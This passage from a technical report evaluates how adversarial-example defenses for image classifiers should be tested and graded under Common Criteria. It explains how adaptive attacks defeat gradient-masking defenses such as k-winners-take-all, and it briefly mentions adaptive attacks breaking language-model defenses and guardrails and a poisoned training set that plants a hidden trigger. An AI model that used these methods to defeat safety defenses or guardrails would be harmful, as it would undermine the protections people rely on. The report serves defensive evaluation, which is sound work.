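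A defense can obfuscate gradients in three ways, and the team found a way around each. If a step has no useful gradient, as with the rounding defense described earlier, the attacker runs the real step forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defense makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many of them. If the computation is so long that the gradient becomes extremely small or large, the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables or uses a smooth approximation again.

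The table gives results for three of the defenses. The attacks could change each pixel by at most about 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The first and last defenses were tested on small photographs and the middle one on a much harder set of images, so the table is not a ranking.

| Defense | How it works | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
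| Thermometer encoding | Writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Resizes the picture at random and adds a blank border | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a similar one that a generative model rates as more probable | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the random resizing defense considered a stronger attack that averaged over many more random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran a version of it, and accuracy fell to zero even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

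Thermometer encoding's designers combined it with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples. They reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made on a different model. An attacker with full knowledge of the model should do better than one without, so the white-box attack was not working properly. The adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% measured for adversarial training alone.

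Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims of the two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients, both of which were forms of adversarial training. The original evaluation of the better-known one had already included all the checks for gradient masking that they recommend.

### A worked case: k-winners-take-all

One of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study masks gradients on purpose. A neural network passes a picture through a series of layers, each of which hands a list of numbers to the next. Between layers, an activation function typically sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. The k-winners-take-all defense uses a function that keeps only the $k$ largest numbers in the list $\mathbf{y}$:

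$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } \mathbf{y},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the version with the best reported results, $k$ is a tenth of the length of the list.

Suppose a layer produces 3.02, 3.00, 1.10 and 0.40 (invented numbers), and the function keeps only the largest and sets the rest to zero. The next layer receives 3.02, 0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the second number to 3.03, the next layer receives 0, 3.03, 0 and 0 instead. The gradient at the original picture does not reflect this change, because a number set to zero has no effect on the output until it becomes the largest.

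The designers tested the defense on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, allowing changes of up to 8 steps per pixel. They claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that these tests were based on the assumption that gradient attacks are always stronger than black-box attacks. This is not true of every model. If a designer rounds the final scores of an undefended network very finely, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a tester can still compare the scores at two points a short distance apart to see which way they slope. The designers had tried only one black-box attack, which made adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network and used them against the original. This attack is often weak because two networks of the same design can differ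 greatly inside if their training started from different random values.

There were other reasons for doubt. The designers had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeats. Some of the attacks were designed to minimise a different measure of distance from the one used for scoring, so they should have done much worse than the others, but they often came within a few percentage points.

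The team first ran the standard gradient attack for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the model's scores along a line leading away from an image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, although the line changed the input by no more than 0.1%. A gradient describes only the flat stretch around the point where it is computed, so following it doesn't guide the attacker toward an adversarial example.

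This suggested measuring the slope over a wider area. At each step, the team used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the average gradient around the current picture. In effect, they were looking for the slope of a smoothed loss,

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\big],$$

where the random change $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 8/255, the same size as the perturbation budget. The jumps largely average out and the overall trend remains. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

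Tramèr and colleagues report that a network of the same type keeps more than 40% robust accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding the defense made the network far less robust. A likely reason is that the defense had severely weakened the attack used to generate the training examples, and adversarial training is only as good as that attack.

### Designers who test their own defenses

Almost no defense papers in 2017 included an adaptive attack. By 2018 about a third did, and by 2020 nearly all did. Designers had run adaptive tests on their own defenses in almost all of the thirteen cases in the 2020 study, but Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of every defense. The designers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

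The thirteen-out-of-thirteen result does not show how often defenses fail in general, because the team chose papers that illustrated different ideas. They say they did not choose them by result. Some defenses also kept part of their accuracy. But every paper had been accepted by a leading conference, so independent reviewers had read it and thought it sound.

The designers made several kinds of mistakes. Some reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The designers of ME-Net, a defense that drops random pixels and reconstructs the picture, repeated their attack from different starting points but did not average over the random choices at each step. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the designers' result of 35% accuracy under attack, then added the averaging and reduced it to 15%. The designers of another defense combined four objectives into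 one that was very hard to optimise, and their attack code left out a standard operation. The defense itself had the same omission, since it used that attack to decide whether a picture was suspicious.

All of this can happen in good faith, because people who have worked hard on a defense easily come to believe in it, as Carlini and colleagues point out, especially once the usual attacks have failed. A commercial vendor faces the same difficulty and also loses a sale if an attack succeeds.

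A contract that only required the vendor to run adaptive tests would therefore have accepted nearly all of the thirteen defenses. The vendor's tests are still useful because an evaluator can treat them as a set of claims to disprove, as Common Criteria treats the security architecture description. The evaluator can start by reproducing the vendor's attack and checking which parts of the defense it did not target.

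Independence helps, but it comes in degrees. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes in-house, contracted and fully independent testers, and describes the last group as free of conflicts of interest. A Common Criteria laboratory is a contracted tester. Independence also does not guarantee skill. Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known techniques for their attacks, and concluded that the defenses' designers had lacked a sound method rather than the right tools.

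### How much the documents add

The k-winners-take-all case gives the first premise only modest support. The defense's paper explained why gradient attacks failed, which pointed Tramèr and colleagues towards the remedy. But they also conclude that attacks using only a model's outputs can match or beat gradient attacks when the gradients are masked, so a broad set of generic tests might have exposed this defense without any documents.

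Other cases support the premise better. The operations that cancelled out on paper and the operation missing from the attack code were both found in source code. Four of the thirteen defenses allow a more direct comparison because a standard automated suite had also attacked them. On two of the four, the suite only partly succeeded, while the tailored attacks broke the defense completely. The suite already had white-box access, so the difference comes from tailoring the attack to the defense. However, four defenses are a small sample, and neither study had a second team attack the same defenses with the model but without the papers and code.

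Tramèr and colleagues (2020) concluded that no automated tool could replace tailoring attacks to each defense. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an automated agent built by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) broke 13% of a set of real defenses.

Documents and code also save evaluators time. Only four of the defenses in the 2018 study had complete public source code, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that the team spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them. A buyer who pays an evaluator by the month should therefore require the vendor to provide the code, the trained model it will deliver, and a simple command that runs the whole defense on one input.

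### Results from 2024 to 2026

The defenses in the 2018 and 2020 studies are now obsolete, but the pattern has continued. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider robustness to small perturbations still largely unsolved and say that many evaluations of defenses still lack rigour. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines a newer image defense and finds that two existing tests for gradient masking would have shown that the defense's original evaluation was untrustworthy.

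Masking can also arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that some classifiers for ballot images had gradients of zero after training because computer arithmetic has limited precision. An evaluator should therefore check for masking even if the vendor's documents mention nothing that would cause it.

Several recent defenses clean up a picture before classifying it, often with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard versions had 0.0% robust accuracy under DiffBreak, a 2025 attack designed for this type of defense. The paper's own defense did much better against the same attack, but its designers ran the test, using 64 pictures in each of three trials. DiffBreak can also change pixels by more than the usual limit, so it may not refute a claim of robustness within that limit.

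Some defenses withstand adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress and reconstruct images. One failed, but those that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) identifies two kinds of defense that withstand adaptive attacks. Adversarial training requires a lot of computation for large models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack, and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Certified defenses come with a proof, but it typically covers only very small changes, and larger ones can still go unnoticed by a person.

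The same problem has appeared outside image classification. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated twelve recent defenses for language models, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that testing with fixed attacks has also led researchers to overrate defenses meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data.

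Buyers cannot rely on academics to find these faults. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that outside researchers broke over 50 published defenses with adaptive attacks, but predicts fewer such checks on language models, because the attacks cost more and many researchers lack the resources or the incentive. An unpublished military system would get no outside checks, so the buyer would have to pay for the evaluation.

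Even a good adaptive attack will not reveal faults in the test set-up. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines a guardrail, a filter meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests. With the same attack, prompts, guardrail and judge, the measured benefit was significant in three of four cases or in none, depending only on the text the testers put in one internal slot. Common Criteria requires the tested configuration to match the Security Target, so an evaluator might notice this if the Security Target describes the slot.

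### The objection that one expert team proves little

A vendor whose defense fails may object that the attack shows only that one expert team could break it with the source code and plenty of time. The vendor may add that most real attackers would have neither, and that a rival's product might have passed only because its evaluators were less skilled.

What an attack shows depends on what the vendor claimed. If the vendor claims that the system keeps 50% accuracy against any change of at most 8 steps per pixel, a single attack that reduces accuracy to zero within that limit refutes the claim, whoever designed the attack. *CWE-bench* (2026) makes a similar point about software security. A working exploit proves that the software is vulnerable, but blocking a known exploit does not prove that the repair is sound, because variants may still work.

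Others can also check the result without trusting the experts. Tramèr and colleagues offered to share their code or adversarial examples with the designers of every defense. Anyone with the model can run an altered picture through it and see the answer. Once the code exists, a much less skilled attacker can use it too, as happens with exploits for ordinary software.

But the objection is fair if the buyer asked only for resistance to a limited attacker. The k-winners-take-all attack needed about two million network evaluations per picture and people who could diagnose the problem. Athalye and colleagues see no point in artificially limiting an attacker's computing power, since a defense that only makes each attack take ten times as long is no more robust. Common Criteria evaluators count time and expertise when they decide whether a product has failed, so they could accept a defense that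 these researchers would call broken.

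## What counts as a successful attack

The second premise is that a vendor can state a claim that an attack either refutes or fails to refute. For a firewall or an operating system, this mostly takes careful drafting. It is harder for a classifier, because a vendor can honestly promise only an error rate, and the Common Criteria verdict on attacks has no obvious place for one.

### A violated requirement and an error rate

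Common Criteria defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can use to violate the product's security functional requirements, which are listed in the Security Target. For example, one requirement might be that only an administrator may read the audit log. An attack succeeds if it violates any of these requirements in the intended environment. In the Michigan case, overwriting a single value in the system segment was enough, even though the rest of the segment was intact.

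The evaluator identifies which attacks worked and calculates how much effort each of those needed. The vulnerability assessment fails if even one successful attack needed less effort than the claimed grade demands. Common Criteria gives the example of a product that claims AVA_VAN.5, which tolerates only attacks rated at 25 points of effort or more, but is broken by an attack rated at 21. It adds that several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together.

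A classifier makes mistakes even when nobody attacks it. Its behaviour comes from training, and people usually cannot tell why it gives a particular answer. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, conclude that nobody can be entirely sure such a system operates correctly under normal circumstances, let alone under attack. All three worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which contributed to the Common Criteria.

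A tester therefore has to separate the errors an attack causes from those that were already there. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, documentation for a tool that tests image models, uses three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of pictures the model labels correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under attack, and adversarial accuracy counts only the pictures it labeled correctly without the attack. If a model labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly and still labels 60 of those correctly after an attack that leaves its other 10 labels wrong, its clean accuracy is 90%, its robust accuracy is 60% and its adversarial accuracy is 67%. Two vendors with equally good systems could quote 60% and 67% "under attack" because they used different measures.

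The contract also has to define what counts as an error. Carlini and colleagues distinguish attackers who want any wrong answer from those who want a particular one. The makers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Labelling a tank as a truck has very different consequences from labelling a truck as a tank, so the buyer of a vehicle classifier may want a separate limit for each error. Systems that also locate objects can miss a vehicle or report one that is not there.

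### A vehicle classifier that keeps 60% accuracy

Suppose a buyer orders a system that labels vehicles in drone pictures, and its Security Target requires correct labels even if an attacker changes each pixel by up to 8 steps. The system's accuracy is 90% on unaltered pictures and 60% under the evaluator's best adaptive attack. Researchers would consider 60% respectable. Tramèr and colleagues report a little over 40% for adversarial training alone against changes of the same size, though on a different set of pictures.

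Suppose also that one competent person can run the attack in a day with free software and no confidential information about the product. Such an attack scores well below 10 points on the Common Criteria scale of effort, which the next section explains. Under the rating table, a product fails at all five grades, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, if an attack scoring fewer than 10 points succeeds. The product therefore fails as soon as one altered picture makes it label a tank as a truck, whatever happens with the other 29.

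Even if the vendor improved the system until it kept 85% accuracy under attack, it would still fail, because some altered pictures would fool it with the same low effort. It would get the same verdict as a system whose accuracy fell to zero. In practice every classifier on sale would probably fail, so the buyer couldn't use the grades to choose between them.

Common Criteria makes a narrow exception for attacks that rely on an unlikely chance occurrence. Its scoring leaves them out, and the evaluator may cite this as a reason for a different rating. The exception might excuse a system that an attacker could fool once in a million attempts, but not one that an attacker fools on a third of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly.

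Some buyers may think the harsh Common Criteria verdict is correct. If the classifier alone decides whether a vehicle may pass a checkpoint, a defense that fails so often after a day's work by an attacker is broken, and the buyer should hear this plainly. But the verdict is of little use if the classifier sorts thousands of pictures for human analysts, because a system that keeps 60% accuracy under attack would help them much more than one that keeps none.

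### Writing the claim as a rate

For the analysts, the answer is to put the rate into the requirement itself. The standard lets authors define requirements that its catalogue lacks, so the Security Target could read:

> When an attacker of moderate attack potential changes each pixel by at most 8 steps, the system shall correctly label at least 60% of the pictures in the buyer's reference set.

This requirement specifies a rate, a set of permitted changes and an attacker. A single picture that fools the model no longer violates it, but an attack method that lowers accuracy to 55% does, even if every other method leaves accuracy at 80%. The rule that one successful attack fails the product then works as it does for a firewall, because it applies to attack methods rather than individual pictures.

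The wording leaves two gaps that a vendor could exploit without breaking the letter of the contract.

An average can hide poor performance on one type of vehicle. If half of the reference pictures show trucks and half show tanks, a system that gets 95% of the trucks and 25% of the tanks right scores 60% overall, but against an enemy with tanks the relevant rate is 25%. The buyer should set a separate rate for each type of vehicle that matters, and perhaps for each range of distance and light.

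The tester also has to combine attack results picture by picture. Suppose the model gets all 100 pictures right at first, one attack fools it on 20 of them, and another fools it on a different 20. A vendor who reports only the strongest single attack will report 80% accuracy. An attacker who can test attacks on a copy of the model will use whichever one works on each picture and bring accuracy down to 60%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting a picture as safe only if every attack tried on it fails.

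The danger an attack poses in the field also depends on its success rate. If each independent attempt succeeds 1% of the time, an enemy who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Whether 1% is low depends on how many attempts the enemy gets and whether anyone would notice the failures.

### Cryptographic algorithms and PINs

Two passages in the evaluation methodology bear on how an evaluator should treat adversarial examples, and they point in opposite directions.

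The first exclusion covers attacks that rely on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm. The evaluator checks that the vendor has implemented the algorithm correctly but does not assess the algorithm itself. Common Criteria leaves that to the national evaluation scheme, which must arrange a separate assessment where one is needed.

The other passage covers direct attack, in which the evaluator tests whether a PIN or password withstands repeated guessing. When people choose the secret, Common Criteria requires the evaluator to assume the worst case. In its worked example, the user picks the shortest PIN allowed, and the evaluator calculates the average time an attacker would need to guess it.

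#### The case for treating a model like an algorithm

Adversarial examples exploit a weakness in the method of learning, so they affect classifiers from many vendors, just as a flaw in a cipher affects every product that uses it. Judging a defense also takes specialist research skill that an ordinary security laboratory may lack. On this view, the evaluator would check that the vendor carried out adversarial training as described and leave specialists to judge whether the technique works.

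The exclusion works for cryptography because governments publish lists of approved algorithms, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard on the American list, after years of public attempts to break them, and a vendor can pick one. Machine learning has no such list. Publication is a poor substitute, since all thirteen defenses broken in the 2020 study had passed peer review at a leading conference. If evaluators excluded adversarial examples from vulnerability analysis, nobody would examine the property the buyer is paying for.

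A list of approved defenses would be harder to use than a list of approved ciphers. Once experts trust a cipher, any randomly chosen key gives essentially the same protection. The protection from adversarial training depends on the training images, the attack used in training and the perturbation budget, so approving the technique would not establish how well the vendor's model is protected.

According to Carlini and colleagues, a defense may rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. A cryptographic key meets both conditions, but a trained model has no equivalent secret. If its parameters leak, the vendor can replace them only by retraining, and the new model may share the old one's weaknesses.

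#### The case for treating a model like a PIN

Direct attack was already the closest match for adversarial examples among the five generic kinds of attack. The strength of the mechanism depends on the particular product, and the evaluator can measure it. The vendor's documents will contain figures, such as accuracy under attack, which the evaluator would have to confirm independently under the methodology. Just as the evaluator assumes the worst case for PINs, the evaluator should test the vehicles, angles and light that favour the enemy. Common Criteria does not limit direct attack to probabilistic mechanisms, since its description also includes "other mechanisms".

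Attacking a classifier differs from guessing a PIN in how the attacker searches. A wrong PIN guess reveals almost nothing, and the evaluator can count the possible PINs and calculate the average time to success. An attacker who sees a classifier's scores learns from each attempt which way to move next. No one can count the altered pictures that would work, and a better attack published next year may find them faster. The figure for a classifier therefore holds only for the attacks the evaluator thought of, while the PIN calculation holds for anyone who has to guess.

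The comparison with PINs is still a better guide than the one with cryptography, mainly because it keeps the attack inside the evaluation. Fingerprint readers, which sometimes accept the wrong finger, may be closer to machine-learning models than either, and evaluators already have experience with their error rates. A buyer could still borrow from cryptography the habit of preferring methods that many people have publicly tried to break.

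### What failed trials prove

Suppose the evaluator takes 300 pictures, attacks each once, and never succeeds. The true success rate need not be zero. If each trial succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is $(1-p)^{300}$. At a rate of 1% this chance is 4.9%. Rates above about 1% would make the result quite surprising, and the usual way to express this is to find the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

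$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If about 300 trials produce no successful attack, the evaluator can report with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without a success.

The trials have to be independent. If the evaluator attacks the same 30 pictures ten times each, and a picture that resists once tends to resist again, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than to 300. Thirty trials without a success support an upper limit on the success rate no lower than about 9.5%. Consecutive frames from one video have the same problem because they are nearly identical.

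The limit also applies only to the attack that the evaluator ran, on pictures like those in the sample. A tester who runs the plain gradient attack on the rounding defense described earlier will record no successes in 300 trials, or in 300,000, because the attack never changes the picture. The limit computed from those trials is correct for the plain attack, and more trials would tighten it, but they would give no information about the adaptive attack, which still makes the classifier label the tank a truck.

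An evaluator cannot draw conclusions about all attacks by trying 300 different ones once each. That would require a random sample from a known collection of attacks, and no such collection exists. The enemy will not choose attacks at random either.

Sampling error also affects the 60% requirement. If the true robust accuracy is exactly 60%, a test on 300 pictures will usually give a result between 54% and 66%. If the pass mark were also 60%, a product that just meets the requirement would fail about half the time. If the buyer wants 95% confidence that the true figure is above 60%, the system has to label at least 195 of the 300 pictures (65%) correctly. The contract should state the number of pictures and the pass mark, because together they determine whether the buyer or the vendor bears the risk of an unlucky sample.

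### Changes that a real enemy could make

A budget of 8 steps per pixel assumes an attacker who can adjust every pixel of the picture that reaches the model. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often make this assumption without stating it. A tank crew cannot adjust every pixel, but it can paint the tank, hang a net on it, smear mud on it or park it at an odd angle. Someone who can rewrite the picture inside the drone's data link may have easier options, such as replacing it. The pixel budget suits a system that accepts picture files from strangers better than one that carries its own camera.

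Physical changes usually cover a small area but change the pixels there a lot. In a picture 200 pixels square, a sticker 30 pixels square covers just over 2% of the area, but it can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255 steps. If the vendor's claim covers only changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, a sticker that makes the model classify every tank as a truck does not violate the claim, even though the system does not work for the buyer.

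Common Criteria grades limit the attacker's effort but not the method of attack, and the evaluator has to consider any possible attack. A pixel budget limits the method, but a vendor can still bring one into the evaluation by writing it into the requirement, because the evaluator tests only what the Security Target claims. A buyer can prevent this by writing a Protection Profile first and basing the permitted changes on its own assessment of the enemy.

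The table suggests how a claim might set limits on different kinds of change.

| What the enemy does | Within 8 steps per pixel? | Limit that a claim could state |
|---|---|---|
| Makes faint changes to the picture file | Yes | Largest change to any pixel |
| Presents the vehicle at an unusual angle | Rarely | Range of angles, distances and light |
| Attaches a printed pattern to the vehicle | No | Share of the visible surface covered |
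| Covers the vehicle with a net or mud | No | Named materials and share covered |
| Plants a hidden trigger in the training data | No | None on the picture; controls on the training data instead |

Berghoff and colleagues give an example of the last kind, in which an attacker adds manipulated pictures to the training data of a traffic-sign classifier. The classifier then mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a 100 speed limit sign. It still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so the usual tests miss the fault. A test limited to faint changes would probably miss it too.

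Realistic limits are harder to check than a pixel budget. Anyone can check whether an altered picture stays within a pixel budget, but two engineers may disagree about how much of a tank a net covers. Wider limits also make the right answer less clear. A tank completely covered by a tarpaulin is still a tank, but no one could fairly expect a classifier to recognise it when a human could not. A buyer could settle this by asking people to label the altered pictures and leaving out those they get wrong.

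Physical tests are also slow, and repainting 300 vehicles is impractical. An evaluator would more likely search for patterns by computer and then try the best few on real vehicles. Testing on real vehicles is important for fairness to the vendor. Common Criteria requires the evaluator to consider how hard it is to turn a laboratory result into a useful attack, for instance to get the rest of a secret key after recovering a few bits. A pattern that works on a screen but fails once someone prints it and photographs it from the air has not yet broken a claim about physical changes.

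The buyer can set more than one budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring attack success over a range of budgets, and suggest that designers of general image defenses also test rotations, shifts and common kinds of image damage. A contract could require 80% accuracy at 2 steps, 60% at 8 steps and a separate rate for stickers covering up to 2% of the vehicle. This would make it easy to spot a system that does well on the first two tests but very badly on the third.

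### Proofs of robustness and EAL7

Some defenses come with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer for a given picture. The four-pixel classifier from the start of this report, without the rounding step, shows how such a proof works. It outputs "tank" if its result is at least 32, and the example picture gives 41. An attacker who can change each of the four pixels by at most $\epsilon$ can lower the result by at most $4\epsilon$, so the answer stays "tank" whenever

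$$41 - 4\epsilon \ge 32, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \epsilon \le 2.25.$$

No attack within 2.25 steps can succeed on this picture, so nobody needs to run one. The proof does not cover the 4-step change used earlier, which fooled the classifier.

Calculating robust accuracy exactly usually takes too much computation for a real network, so designers calculate a cautious limit instead. The share of test pictures that the model labels correctly, and for which there is a proof that no permitted change alters the label, is a lower limit on robust accuracy. An attack gives an upper limit. If a vendor can prove 45% and the evaluator's best attack leaves 60%, the true figure for those pictures is between 45% and 60%. This is much better evidence than the attack alone, because a stronger attack can lower the 60%, but never below 45%.

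Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but see a serious limitation in that a proof covers particular pictures and gives the buyer no certainty about the next one. A tank picture that gives 33 instead of 41 is safe only up to a quarter of a step. The system could repeat the calculation for each new picture in the field and send those without a proof to a person. A proof would show that no attack within the budget had changed the answer, but the model may still have mislabelled the vehicle.

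In 2019, Carlini and colleagues reported that the best defenses without proofs often had far better estimated robustness than defenses with proofs, and that verifying even modest networks was often computationally infeasible. Certified defenses still typically cover only very small changes to the input.

At EAL7, Common Criteria requires a formal model of the security policies and a formal design. Both have defined syntax, meanings and rules of inference, so a reader can check each step of a proof. The vendor can then prove, for example, that no sequence of operations in the model moves secret data to an unclassified user. The proof also covers sequences that nobody has tried. ISO/IEC (2026) keeps EAL7 in the new edition of the part of the standard that defines it.

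A classifier lacks the starting point for such a proof because nobody has a formal definition of a tank to compare the network with, which is why people train a network. A designer can formally state that small changes to a picture do not change the answer, but this does not cover whether the answer is correct. Berghoff and colleagues call formal verification of neural networks at least extremely difficult. A vendor should therefore not describe a robustness proof as EAL7 assurance, though it is good evidence that small changes do not change the answer.

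Even at EAL7, which requires a proof, AVA_VAN.5 still requires the evaluator to try to break the product. A proof about a formal model may not hold for the product that the vendor built from it. For a machine-learning defense with a proof, the evaluator could check whether the code calculates what the proof assumes, whether rounding errors invalidate the result, and how the system responds to a physical attack such as a sticker.

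## Grading attacks by the effort they need

The claim drafted for the vehicle classifier specifies an attacker of moderate attack potential. The third premise is that an evaluator can tell which attacks such an attacker could carry out. The evaluation methodology has a points table for this, which an evaluator can apply unchanged to an attack on a classifier, but the total then depends heavily on what the vendor keeps secret and what others have published.

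### Five factors and a total

Common Criteria evaluators grade an attack by the total effort it needs, from suspecting a weakness to exploiting it. They score five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to two weeks 2, up to a month 4, up to two months 7, up to three months 10, up to four months 13, up to five months 15, up to six months 17, longer 19 |
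| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is impossible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Some of these levels are narrower than their names suggest. A proficient person knows how that type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and how to devise new attacks. Several proficient people still count as proficient. "Multiple experts" applies only when separate steps need experts in different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. The vendor shares restricted information under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps sensitive information within particular teams, and lets only a few individuals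 see critical information. Access is easy if the attacker needs the product for less than a day and uses fewer than ten copies. An attacker who needs two weeks to recover a key that its owner changes every week has no window of opportunity.

The total puts the attack in a band, and the band determines which grades the product can still meet.

| Points | Attacker needed | Grades the product can still pass | Grades it fails |
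|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3 | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | All five | None |

An attacker can often trade one factor for another. IPA gives the example of a password, which a layman can guess over a long period and a proficient person with many computers can guess quickly. The evaluator therefore scores every route that works, and the verdict depends on the one with the lowest score. The author of a Protection Profile can also use the table to choose a grade, by scoring the attacks that must not succeed and picking a grade that covers the highest total.

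Common Criteria defines attack potential in terms of expertise, resources and motivation, but the table has no row for motivation. Motivation is hard to quantify because the value of a target is subjective and a strong motive does not give a probability of attack. But a determined enemy will acquire more expertise and better equipment, and a military buyer can allow for this when choosing a grade.

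The point values are conventions based on judgement, such as the decision to count an expert (6 points) for slightly less than two months of work (7 points). Common Criteria warns that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for the type of technology and its environment. It tells evaluators to consult the evaluation authority, which may prescribe a different method. Evaluators may also choose a value between two levels when a factor falls near a boundary.

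### Two official examples

In the first of two examples from IPA, an expert adapts an attack tool from the Internet and breaks a product within two weeks. The time scores 2, the expertise 6 and the modified tool 4 as specialised equipment. Knowledge and access score 0, for a total of 12. The product therefore passes at EAL1 to EAL3, which require resistance to a basic attacker, and fails at EAL4.

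In the companion example, someone has already published a tool that works without changes. A proficient person downloads it and succeeds within a day, for a total of 3, and the product fails at every level. The two products could be identical, with the second scoring lower because the published tool replaces the expert's work. IPA therefore tells evaluators to search thoroughly for published tools before they calculate a score.

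The other official example is the PIN calculation in the evaluation methodology. Users choose a PIN of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, minus 14 runs, or 5,026. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth failure but resets its count after five minutes, so an attacker can enter five PINs every five minutes without triggering the lock and make 2,513 guesses in about 42 hours.

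Common Criteria then gives a total of 1 point, which it rates below basic, for a layman with standard equipment, no knowledge of the product and easy access. Its own tables give 2 points, 1 for 42 hours and 1 for easy access. Strictly, 42 hours at a terminal is more than easy access allows, and moderate access would bring the total to 5. A total of 1 would be right if access were unlimited, which fits the example's statement that nobody effectively controls the terminals. The tables also have no rating below basic, since the basic band starts at 0.

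The product fails all five grades under any of these readings. But if the same disagreement about access made the total either 9 or 10, it would decide the verdict.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

Smartcard evaluators use their own version of the table. The European text is *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices*, from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA lists the final version, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that applies.

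The main change is that evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Finding an attack includes developing it and showing that it works, and produces a script with step-by-step instructions. The evaluator then assumes that a different attacker follows the script against another card. ENISA accepts that this is a worst case, because rival criminal groups may not share what they know. Evaluators add the two scores, but card issuers also want to see them separately to judge the danger if someone publishes the script.

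Thiebeauld (2015) gives an example in which an attacker extracts a secret key from a chip by statistical analysis.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month, 3 | Under a day, 3 |
| Expertise | Expert, 5 | Proficient, 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical, 6 | Public, 0 |
| Copies of the product | Fewer than ten, 0 | Fewer than ten, 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised, 3 | Specialised, 4 |
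| Total | 17 | 9 |

The sum is 26. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, a smartcard resists a basic attacker if the lowest-scoring attack on it gets 16 to 20 points, an enhanced-basic attacker at 21 to 24, a moderate attacker at 25 to 30 and a high attacker from 31. Below 16 it gets no rating. These labels name the attacker the card resists, whereas those in the general table name the attacker who would succeed. The chip in the example resists a moderate attacker, but 17 of its 26 points are for work that has to be done only once.

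Some attacks are as hard to repeat as they are to find. Mao (2025) describes an attack on a hardware security box in which the attacker disturbs the supply voltage while the box checks the signature on new firmware, so that the box accepts a forgery. The clue was that the box returned different error messages when it received faulty firmware. Repeating the attack scores 14, the same as finding it, because a second attacker also needs special equipment and a supply of boxes.

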